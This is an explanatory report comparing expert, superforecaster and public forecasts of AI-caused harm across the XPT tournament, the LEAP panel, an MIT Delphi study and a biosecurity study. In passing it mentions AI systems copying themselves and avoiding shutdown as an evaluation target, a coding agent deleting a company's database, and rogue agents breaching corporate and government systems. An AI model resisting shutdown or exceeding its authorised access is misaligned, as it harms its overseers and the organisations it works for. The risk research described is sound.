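Participants who were worried about AI expected scaling laws to hold, meaning that models would keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data. Less worried participants thought that regulation, a shortage of data or the need for a new breakthrough would slow progress, and they noted that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. The teams also argued about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and about whether anyone would give such systems control of anything important. Sceptics expected governments and companies to see the danger and refuse, while others replied that the systems would be too efficient to turn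 down.

Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, saw some people concede that they had overlooked a fact and change their forecasts. In other exchanges, an expert would say that a forecast rested on Ord's book, a superforecaster would answer that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and both would repeat their points.

The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants who commented under the institute's announcement described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind a disagreement. Karger's team didn't require live conversations or assign anyone to steer disputes towards their central point. The XPT therefore shows that months of written argument on an online platform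 did little to persuade participants, but it doesn't show whether a better format would have done more.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Experts and superforecasters both put the risk from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004 percent. This is evidence against the idea that experts give higher numbers for every risk, whether because they are badly calibrated or because they chose careers in dangers that worry them. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there is no such record for AI, and Karger thinks the groups disagree when there is no history to calculate from.

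Another possibility is that the groups expected different things from the technology. The AI experts predicted that a system with a long list of advanced abilities would arrive in 2046, and the superforecasters predicted 2060, a modest gap for a question about the rest of the century. They differed far more on what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Many superforecasters evidently expected very capable AI but did not expect it to transform the economy quickly.

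A survey after the tournament allows a more direct test. The organisers asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens. In one, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, meaning either that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or that AI had changed the world as profoundly in some other way. In another, they assumed that AI made the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year.

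| AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Assuming artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Assuming growth above 15 percent by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who answered the later survey. The other rows cover 23 AI experts and use a looser definition of extinction. The ratios in the lower rows are smaller than 9, so expectations about the technology seem to explain part of the gap. But even when both groups assumed the same breakthrough, the experts thought extinction three to six times as likely as the superforecasters did, so the groups disagreed about more than whether such AI would arrive.

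Near-term predictions explained even less. The organisers found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave very similar answers to the short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions would not show which group was right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk…* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, all of them short-run.

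In a 2025 journal article, the organisers suggested a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that supports their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the result. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The organisers argued that someone who weighed the evidence impartially would not become more extreme just because the date was further off.

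The overestimates suggest something of the kind, since Erin made the same mistake in the scoring example. But in the interview, Karger also gave an innocent explanation for the pattern in the forecasts. An exponential curve looks much like a flat line at the start, so two careful people can agree about 2024 and disagree about 2100 because one expects the curve to take off. Sceptics don't risk embarrassment either, since they can write 0.001 percent for 2100 and never hear that they were wrong.

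### Testing the explanations in a smaller group

The institute's adversarial collaboration examined the disagreement with 22 people chosen to make it as sharp as possible. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the worried members put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the XPT's extinction forecasts because existential catastrophe is a wider category.

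Karger described four explanations for the disagreement that the project examined. The simplest was that participants in the XPT hadn't engaged with one another properly. The project's 22 participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it, and Karger thought that by the end they understood one another's arguments well, but they still barely converged. He acknowledged that critics could say the engagement was poor this time too, but he saw no sign that a thousand hours would have worked better.

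The researchers also looked for near-term events that would bring the two sides together. They asked each person how likely an event was by 2030 and how their estimate of the danger would change if it happened. One concerned whether an independent evaluator, such as the testing organisation METR, would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This event would have changed the worried group's estimates more than any other. The sceptics said it would raise their own estimate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, a tenfold increase, but they gave it only a 1 percent chance of happening:

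expected increase = 1 percent × (1 percent − 0.1 percent) = 0.009 percentage points

The best question would narrow a gap of roughly 25 points by about 1 point (the interview gives slightly different estimates from the report). An event can matter a great deal to someone who never expects to see it, but it is a poor test unless it occurs.

Karger thought the evidence favoured the two remaining explanations: that the groups disagree about the longer run, and that their worldviews differ in ways that go beyond AI. In the XPT, people who feared AI more also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war more, which fits the second explanation. But the researchers had selected a tiny sample of people for their opposed views, so the project explains the extremes better than it explains the tournament's typical superforecaster or AI expert.

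Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about what to do than about probability. In surveys before and after the XPT, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked how they would divide 50 billion dollars if the world spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters answered this question by putting nuclear war first and AI second. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the bigger danger could still give the next 10,000 dollars to AI if they believe AI safety has received too little so far.

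## How likely do the 2026 panellists think a smaller AI disaster is?

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters far smaller than the AI catastrophe defined in the XPT. The median expert on LEAP gave a 62 percent chance of a harm event, defined as at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent.

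### Who sits on LEAP

LEAP began in June 2025 as a monthly survey. Murphy and colleagues recruited prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, without selecting for an interest in catastrophes. The early waves covered subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companionship. As a group, LEAP's experts are therefore probably less worried about disasters than people who sign up for a conference or tournament about them.

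Fewer than a quarter of the expert panellists are computer scientists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. "AI expert" here often means someone who studies AI's effects on the economy or government rather than someone who builds AI. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these fields in the first three waves, though none of those waves was mainly about disasters.

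The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been especially active participants in earlier research, and the institute weights the group's answers to match the US population.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Besides harm events, it covered global catastrophes from any cause, AI catastrophes, losses from cybercrime, democracies becoming authoritarian, and government limits on releasing AI models. For many of these questions, panellists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. They also explained their answers in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on the whole survey. If the ninth took about as long, a typical expert spent a few minutes on harm events, while participants in the XPT had months to argue about their forecasts.

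### What counts as a harm event

The institute's summary of the wave does not explain what counts as a single event. Suppose the same faulty software killed 60 people in 60 separate car crashes. That would be a harm event only if the crashes counted as one event rather than sixty.

The outcome of a forecast can depend on such details. Panellists in the ninth wave also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

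LEAP's wording has also drawn criticism. In an earlier wave, the institute asked panellists to predict whether the average panellist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that the institute was wrong to treat the answers as forecasts of progress itself. A panellist might expect rapid progress but doubt that the panel would recognise it. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood. The harm-event medians don't depend on that question, since the institute reported them without assuming a particular speed of progress.

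Panellists most often expected a harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

### Why 100 billion dollars?

Fifty deaths and a hundred billion dollars are an odd pair of thresholds. Other definitions also require either a number of deaths or a sum of money, and we can compare them by dividing the money by the deaths. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said his group defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The group took these thresholds from certain laws on frontier AI (the most capable models).

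Metaculus' question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has two versions, one with a threshold of 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage and the other with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, and one of the dashboard's thresholds is 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars.

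| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, larger AI malfunction | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Casper's group, in the Harvard Gazette | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Metaculus, smaller AI malfunction | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute dashboard | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
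| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic outcome | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

LEAP's figure per death is about 900 times the dashboard's. At the dashboard's rate, fifty deaths would correspond to $110 million, so the institute may have written "billion" where it meant "million".

The forecasts fit "billion" better than "million". In January 2025, the median forecast of 135 Metaculus users was a 75 percent chance of the smaller malfunction before 2032. A threshold of 50 deaths or 100 million dollars would be easier to reach than the one in that Metaculus question, and it would cover deliberate attacks as well as malfunctions. Yet the LEAP panellists' answers imply only about a 16 to 18 percent chance of a harm event by 2031, as calculated in the next part of this section. That is much closer to the 25 percent chance that 36 Metaculus forecasters gave the larger malfunction in December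 2024. The comparison is rough, because the Metaculus users were different people who answered well over a year earlier.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts support the same conclusion. Victims reported losses of nearly 21 billion dollars to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected that total to reach 46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and 70 billion if it progressed rapidly. These totals combine many separate crimes, so they don't give the chance of a single large one. But people who expected losses on that scale would probably have put the chance of a single AI-driven loss of 100 million dollars within 24 years above 62 percent.

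If "billion" is right, the forecasts are mostly about deaths. A cyberattack would have to cost nearly five times the FBI's total for 2025 to qualify through damage alone, so most qualifying cyberattacks would probably kill people, perhaps by shutting down hospitals. The 62 percent is then roughly the chance the experts give that AI will cause at least one accident or attack as deadly as a small airliner crash.

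### When panellists expect it

The institute also asked when a harm event would happen, assuming one does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035.

Multiplying by the chance that a harm event happens at all removes the assumption. If the condition was that one happens by the end of 2050, then:

experts, by 2031 = 62 percent × 25 percent = 15.5 percent

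superforecasters, by 2031 = 70 percent × 25 percent = 17.5 percent

| Harm event by the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | about 16% | about 18% |
| 2035 | 31% | 35% |
| 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The figures for 2031 and 2035 would be higher if panellists instead assumed that a harm event happens at some point, even if after 2050. Someone who gives a harm event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and an 80 percent chance eventually would then be giving it a 20 percent chance by 2031. The figures also come from multiplying medians, which carries the same risk as dividing them.

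These dates are close to what a constant danger would produce. If the chance of a first harm event were 3.9 percent in every year from mid-2026, the total chance would reach about 20 percent by the end of 2031, 31 percent by the end of 2035 and 62 percent by the end of 2050. The experts' forecasts for 2031 and 2035 are 16 and 31 percent, so they seem to expect slightly less danger over the next five years and a roughly steady rate afterwards.

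A steady rate is surprising if AI becomes more capable and more widely used every year. Panellists may expect safety measures to improve as quickly as the systems do. But uncertainty alone can also produce a steady rate. A forecaster might not know whether AI is accident-prone or fairly safe. If no harm event had happened by 2040, she would conclude that AI was probably fairly safe and lower her forecast for 2041. Her forecasts for later years already allow for this, so they can stay level even if she thinks the danger grows over time in both cases.

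### Differences between the groups

The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives medians but not the number of respondents or how far their answers varied. Earlier waves give a rough idea of how meaningful the gaps between groups are. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median expert gave 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81 percent and another quarter gave less than 30 percent.

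Suppose the harm-event forecasts varied as much, and as many people answered as in the second wave. The middle half of the answers would span 51 points, which in a bell-shaped distribution means a standard deviation of about 38 points. The standard error of a median, meaning how far it typically moves from one random sample to another, is then about:

1.25 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of people)

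That is 6 points for the 58 superforecasters and 3 points for the 277 experts, or about 7 points for the difference between their medians. The observed difference is 8 points, so superforecasters as a whole may be no more worried about harm events than experts. The 27-point gap between experts and the public is far too large to explain this way.

The public's lower forecast may come partly from an expectation of slower progress. In the eighth wave, a month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would manage 80 percent success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. People who think AI will stay weak for longer have less reason to expect it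 to cause a disaster soon. That may not explain the whole gap, because even with slow progress, AI could become dangerous within 24 years.

The public was the least optimistic group about AI overall, so optimism does not explain its forecast. In the same wave, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters. The superforecasters were the most optimistic and also gave the highest chance of a harm event. These views are consistent, because fifty deaths are few compared with the benefits that some panellists expect. In the tenth wave, for example, the median expert forecast about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly.

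The superforecasters gave higher numbers than the experts for some sizes of disaster, but for an AI catastrophe by 2050 their median was lower, at 0.88 percent compared with the experts' 2 percent. The superforecasters' figure is harder to check because the institute's summary of the ninth wave leaves it out, but it is consistent with the XPT, where superforecasters also gave a much lower chance of an AI catastrophe than AI experts did.

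### After the ninth wave

LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers disease, life expectancy, economic growth, the value people place on AI, and life satisfaction. It includes no question about harm.

The harm-event forecasts therefore date from before the summer of 2026. By October, according to the Harvard Gazette, rogue agents (AI systems acting without authorisation) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. Many of the breaches were disclosed in the few months before the article, after the panel had answered. The article still described the first big AI-enabled tragedy as a future event. A panel that had seen these breaches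 might give higher forecasts for cyberattacks, or lower ones if the absence of mass deaths reassured it.

The institute's dashboard does include smaller harms. Since September 2026, it has published forecasts of the total damage from AI incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. Each forecast is the median of four AI models' answers. The dashboard adds up harm across incidents, whereas LEAP asked about a single event, so several small accidents could together pass one of the dashboard's thresholds without any of them counting as a harm event.

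## Why did the MIT study of 272 experts give much higher numbers?

LEAP's answers imply that the median expert sees about a 16 percent chance of a harm event by the end of 2031. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave higher probabilities to what sounds like a far worse outcome. Those who rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities, one of 24 categories of risk, put the chance of catastrophic harm from them by September 2030 at 21.5 percent on average. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths.

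Earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 2 percent for one by 2050, which implies at most 2 percent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap with the tournaments to their own more lenient definition, which requires a million deaths instead of about 800 million. That explains only part of the difference, because LEAP's harm event requires just 50 deaths, or the same 100 billion dollars, and LEAP's estimate for it was still lower.

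### Three rounds and 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and the written reasons help people notice when they have misread a question. It is still hard to tell whether someone who moves towards the group has learned something or just conformed.

Saeri and colleagues ran their rounds in September, October and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Between rounds they showed the experts charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries of the comments, some written by an AI system. One summary mentioned experts who thought AI has no goals of its own. Another expert objected that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters. The survey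 form came prefilled with each person's earlier answers, which stayed the same unless the person changed them. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They include toxic content, loss of privacy, unemployment, weapons, and AI that pursues goals that conflict with those of its users. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

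### What counted as catastrophic

For each category, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The full scale describes ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here, at each level.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption | Slight irregularities at most |
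| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city loses power | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Several countries lose power | Global collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

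According to MIT FutureTech, experts were to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. An outcome therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any one of the ten columns.

The scale's top levels are not equally bad across kinds of harm. In April 2025, a blackout cut power across most of Spain and Portugal. If AI had caused it, an expert could have called it catastrophic because the scale gives "multiple countries without power" as an example, although the death toll was nowhere near a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. They tested the scale on six experts beforehand and adjusted it, but say a scale covering so many kinds of harm will always be somewhat imprecise.

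The test also left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels. Catastrophic losses originally began at 10 billion dollars, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to 100 billion. They left the top of the severe level at 10 billion, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Anyone who rounded up added points to the catastrophic level for a loss that might have been only 20 billion dollars.

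### The probabilities

Experts gave separate answers for business as usual, in which companies and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards, and for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 categories.

Saeri and colleagues rank the categories by expected severity. They number the severity levels from 1 to 5, multiply each number by the probability of its level, and add up the results, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains. Someone who assigns probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent to levels 1 through 5 gets a score of 2.55. The table shows the five categories with the highest scores, ordered by their probability of catastrophic harm.

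| Risk category | Experts in the field | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

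The score is a poor guide to the worst outcomes because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. The experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, much higher than for false information, but it did not make the top five.

With pragmatic mitigations, five categories stayed above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). All 24 categories stayed above 5 percent.

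The business-as-usual figures are conditional forecasts. The experts in the MIT study had to assume that governments and companies wouldn't add any safeguards, whereas XPT participants had to allow for the possibility that they would respond to danger. An expert who thought the two scenarios equally likely would give dangerous capabilities about 17 percent, halfway between 21.5 and 12.

The effect of mitigations is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations in one sentence because they feared that a specific budget would steer the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Asking each expert about both scenarios may also have led them to lower their second estimate by a convenient amount. One panellist noticed that their estimate had dropped by about 5 points and wondered how much of that was bias.

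MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established frameworks for managing risk. The frameworks it cites are American dam safety guidelines. Probabilities for dams have a firmer basis, because engineers can inspect a dam and estimate how many people live below it. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that 10 percent is only a convenient level for comparing categories.

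### Harm that adds up over five years

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the survey asked experts how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk over five years. An expert could reasonably have added up thousands of small losses to reach a given level, whereas LEAP asked about a single event.

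Some panellists did add up smaller losses. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of 20 billion dollars a year. The scale has no such threshold, but 20 billion a year for five years comes to 100 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025, at nearly 21 billion dollars, would also reach that total if they continued for five years and AI caused all of them. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars a year were out of work for a year, they would lose 100 billion dollars in salaries, which would count as catastrophic harm even if society as a whole were flourishing.

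Most panellists can't have read the threshold in these ways, because it would then be so easy to reach that the figure for weapons and cyberattacks would be close to 100 percent instead of 21. But a minority who did could have raised the average substantially. With 84 people rating that category, each one who answered 100 percent instead of zero would raise the mean by 1.2 points, so ten of them would account for more than half of the 21 percent.

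The experts also had to decide how much harm to blame on AI. One asked whether they should count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, which keeps them from getting transplants. The formula does harm, but without it the same patients might need an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Another panellist, writing about the loss of a shared sense of reality, cited the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the Covid pandemic.

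When co-author Peter Slattery announced the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. He suggested that if they would be similar, AI might not have increased the risks, and might only have become associated with them because people are building it into everything. The study can't test this because it included no version of the questions without AI. The objection seems stronger for environmental harm and inequality, which have many other causes, than for AI that pursues its own goals.

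### Means and medians

The XPT and LEAP figures are medians, while the MIT study's are means. Saeri and colleagues had a good reason to use means, because the means for the five severity levels add up to 100 percent and medians usually don't. They also report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. For example, one expert gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophic harm. Another gave discrimination no chance of it, splitting all 100 points between the substantial and severe levels.

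The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how much individual answers varied. A 95 percent interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of people gives the standard deviation. For dangerous capabilities, assuming that all 120 specialists answered:

standard deviation = (26.4 − 16.9) ÷ 3.92 × √120 ≈ 27 points

Answers can't go below zero, so a mean of 21.5 percent with a standard deviation of 27 implies many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, ten invented experts who answered 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 60 and 80 percent would have almost exactly that mean and spread, but their median would be 10 percent. If the real answers look similar, reporting medians would cut the headline figure by about half, though it would still be far above the tournaments' estimates. The researchers have made their data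 public, so readers can check the actual medians.

### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge of the harms associated with AI. Candidates needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited by the first two routes, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. People who think AI is mostly harmless are less likely to spend two years working on its harms, and probably less likely to answer such an invitation. LEAP selected its experts differently.

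The researchers list this among the study's limitations. They also warn that people who rate only their own specialism may be especially worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weaker defence of the probabilities. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', so the choice of panel could easily matter more than the choice between a mean and a median.

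They also reply that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms, and cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave the larger AI malfunction a 25 percent chance. That question requires only a thousandth as many deaths and allows more time, so its similar probability is weak support for 21.5 percent. Agreement within an order of magnitude is also a loose standard, since an estimate of 2.5 percent would meet it.

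### Five boxes to fill

The answer format may also have raised the numbers. When people divide a total among listed options, they tend to spread it too evenly. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often each cause on a list keeps a car from starting, and left several causes off some of the lists. People with the shorter lists should have moved the missing causes' share to the entry for all other problems. They moved only a small part of it there and spread the rest over the causes still listed.

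Craig Fox and Robert Clemen studied the general effect in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). In five studies, people's probabilities leaned towards an equal share for each option, whichever options the researchers listed. Fox and Clemen called this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. They proposed that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The effect was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it.

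With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20 percent each. Suppose an expert really believes that catastrophic harm has a 1 percent chance, but gives a quarter of the weight to the equal share:

answer = (0.25 × 20 percent) + (0.75 × 1 percent) = 5.75 percent

That is nearly six times what the expert believes. An expert who believed 40 percent would be pulled down, to 35 percent.

Some panellists effectively had fewer levels to choose from. One assigned zero probability to minor harm from competitive dynamics because a chatbot had already been involved in a teenager's suicide. A panellist who rules out the two lowest of the five levels and splits the probability equally among the rest gives each 33 percent.

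The results are consistent with such a pull. The 24 categories include risks as different as toxic content and biological weapons, yet the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent in every one. One panellist wrote that catastrophic outcomes from toxic content alone were unlikely within five years, but still gave them a small probability. Small probabilities like that raise the average when nearly everyone includes one.

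If the theory is right, however, a yes-or-no forecast should be pulled up even more than a forecast with five levels, because an equal share of two answers is 50 percent. Yet the XPT's participants made yes-or-no forecasts and gave tiny numbers. Perhaps people don't think of "AI kills a tenth of humanity" and "it doesn't" as two categories that each need a share, but feel they should put something in each of five boxes on a form. Giving half of a panel a version with the top level split at 100 million deaths would help to test this. If the two new levels together received noticeably more points than the single level did, the number of levels would account for some of the high estimates.

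Saeri and colleagues used five levels for a different reason. Asking each expert to pick the most likely level would have hidden their uncertainty, and adding more levels would have lengthened an already long survey.

### Does 18 times 10 percent mean a catastrophe is likely?

It is tempting to conclude from 18 categories at 10 percent or more that at least one catastrophe is almost certain. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance and they were independent, meaning that one happening told you nothing about the others, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times:

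chance of at least one = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 percent

The result rises to 93 percent with the actual figures for the five categories in the table, 10 percent for 13 of the others and 5 percent for the remaining six.

At the other extreme, the categories might overlap completely, so that every less likely catastrophe happens only in futures where the most likely one happens too. The chance of at least one would then equal the largest single figure, 21.5 percent. (This is approximate, since different experts rated different categories.)

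Most plausible cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI turns out to be very hard to manage, in which case each of the 18 catastrophes has a 45 percent chance. Otherwise each has a 1.25 percent chance. Every category still has a 10 percent chance overall:

(0.2 × 45 percent) + (0.8 × 1.25 percent) = 10 percent

But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 36 percent, because the disasters mostly happen together in the same bad futures.

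Saeri and colleagues caution against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They didn't ask experts for that probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap a good deal. An AI-assisted bioweapon already fits two of them, and it could count under competitive dynamics and governance failure as well if a company had rushed out the model. One panellist gave governance failure 40 percent because it causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm because they thought its consequences belonged under other categories.

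## What do other studies say about losses between these extremes?

Several studies ask about losses between LEAP's fifty deaths and the XPT's tenth of humanity. Their thresholds range from an epidemic with 100,000 deaths to harm as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Because the studies asked different kinds of people different kinds of questions, the probabilities sometimes rise with the threshold, whereas a single consistent forecaster's never would.

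### More than 100,000 deaths from an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) might change the risk of human-caused epidemics. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, so they may have worried about the subject more than most biologists do.

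The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether or not AI played any part. In the institute's follow-up study, "human-caused" covers laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases.

To estimate AI's contribution, the institute described thirteen capabilities LLMs might gain and asked how each would change the forecast. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Another was enabling many non-experts to make live influenza virus.

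| What the expert assumes | Median expert's chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and defend the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Under the second, major economies would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Based on the median forecasts, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk in the influenza scenario, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85 points of that increase.

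These are conditional forecasts, so AI may not account for the whole increase. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains the problem with an election. A forecaster may think a weak economy is more likely if the Democrats win, because a weak economy under a Republican president would help them win. The forecast could be correct even if a Democratic government did the economy no harm. Similarly, an expert who imagines LLMs passing the virology test by early 2026 may also imagine that other tools for biologists have improved faster than expected, and raise the forecast partly for that reason.

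The virology condition was met by April 2025, months after the experts had answered. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team by then. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

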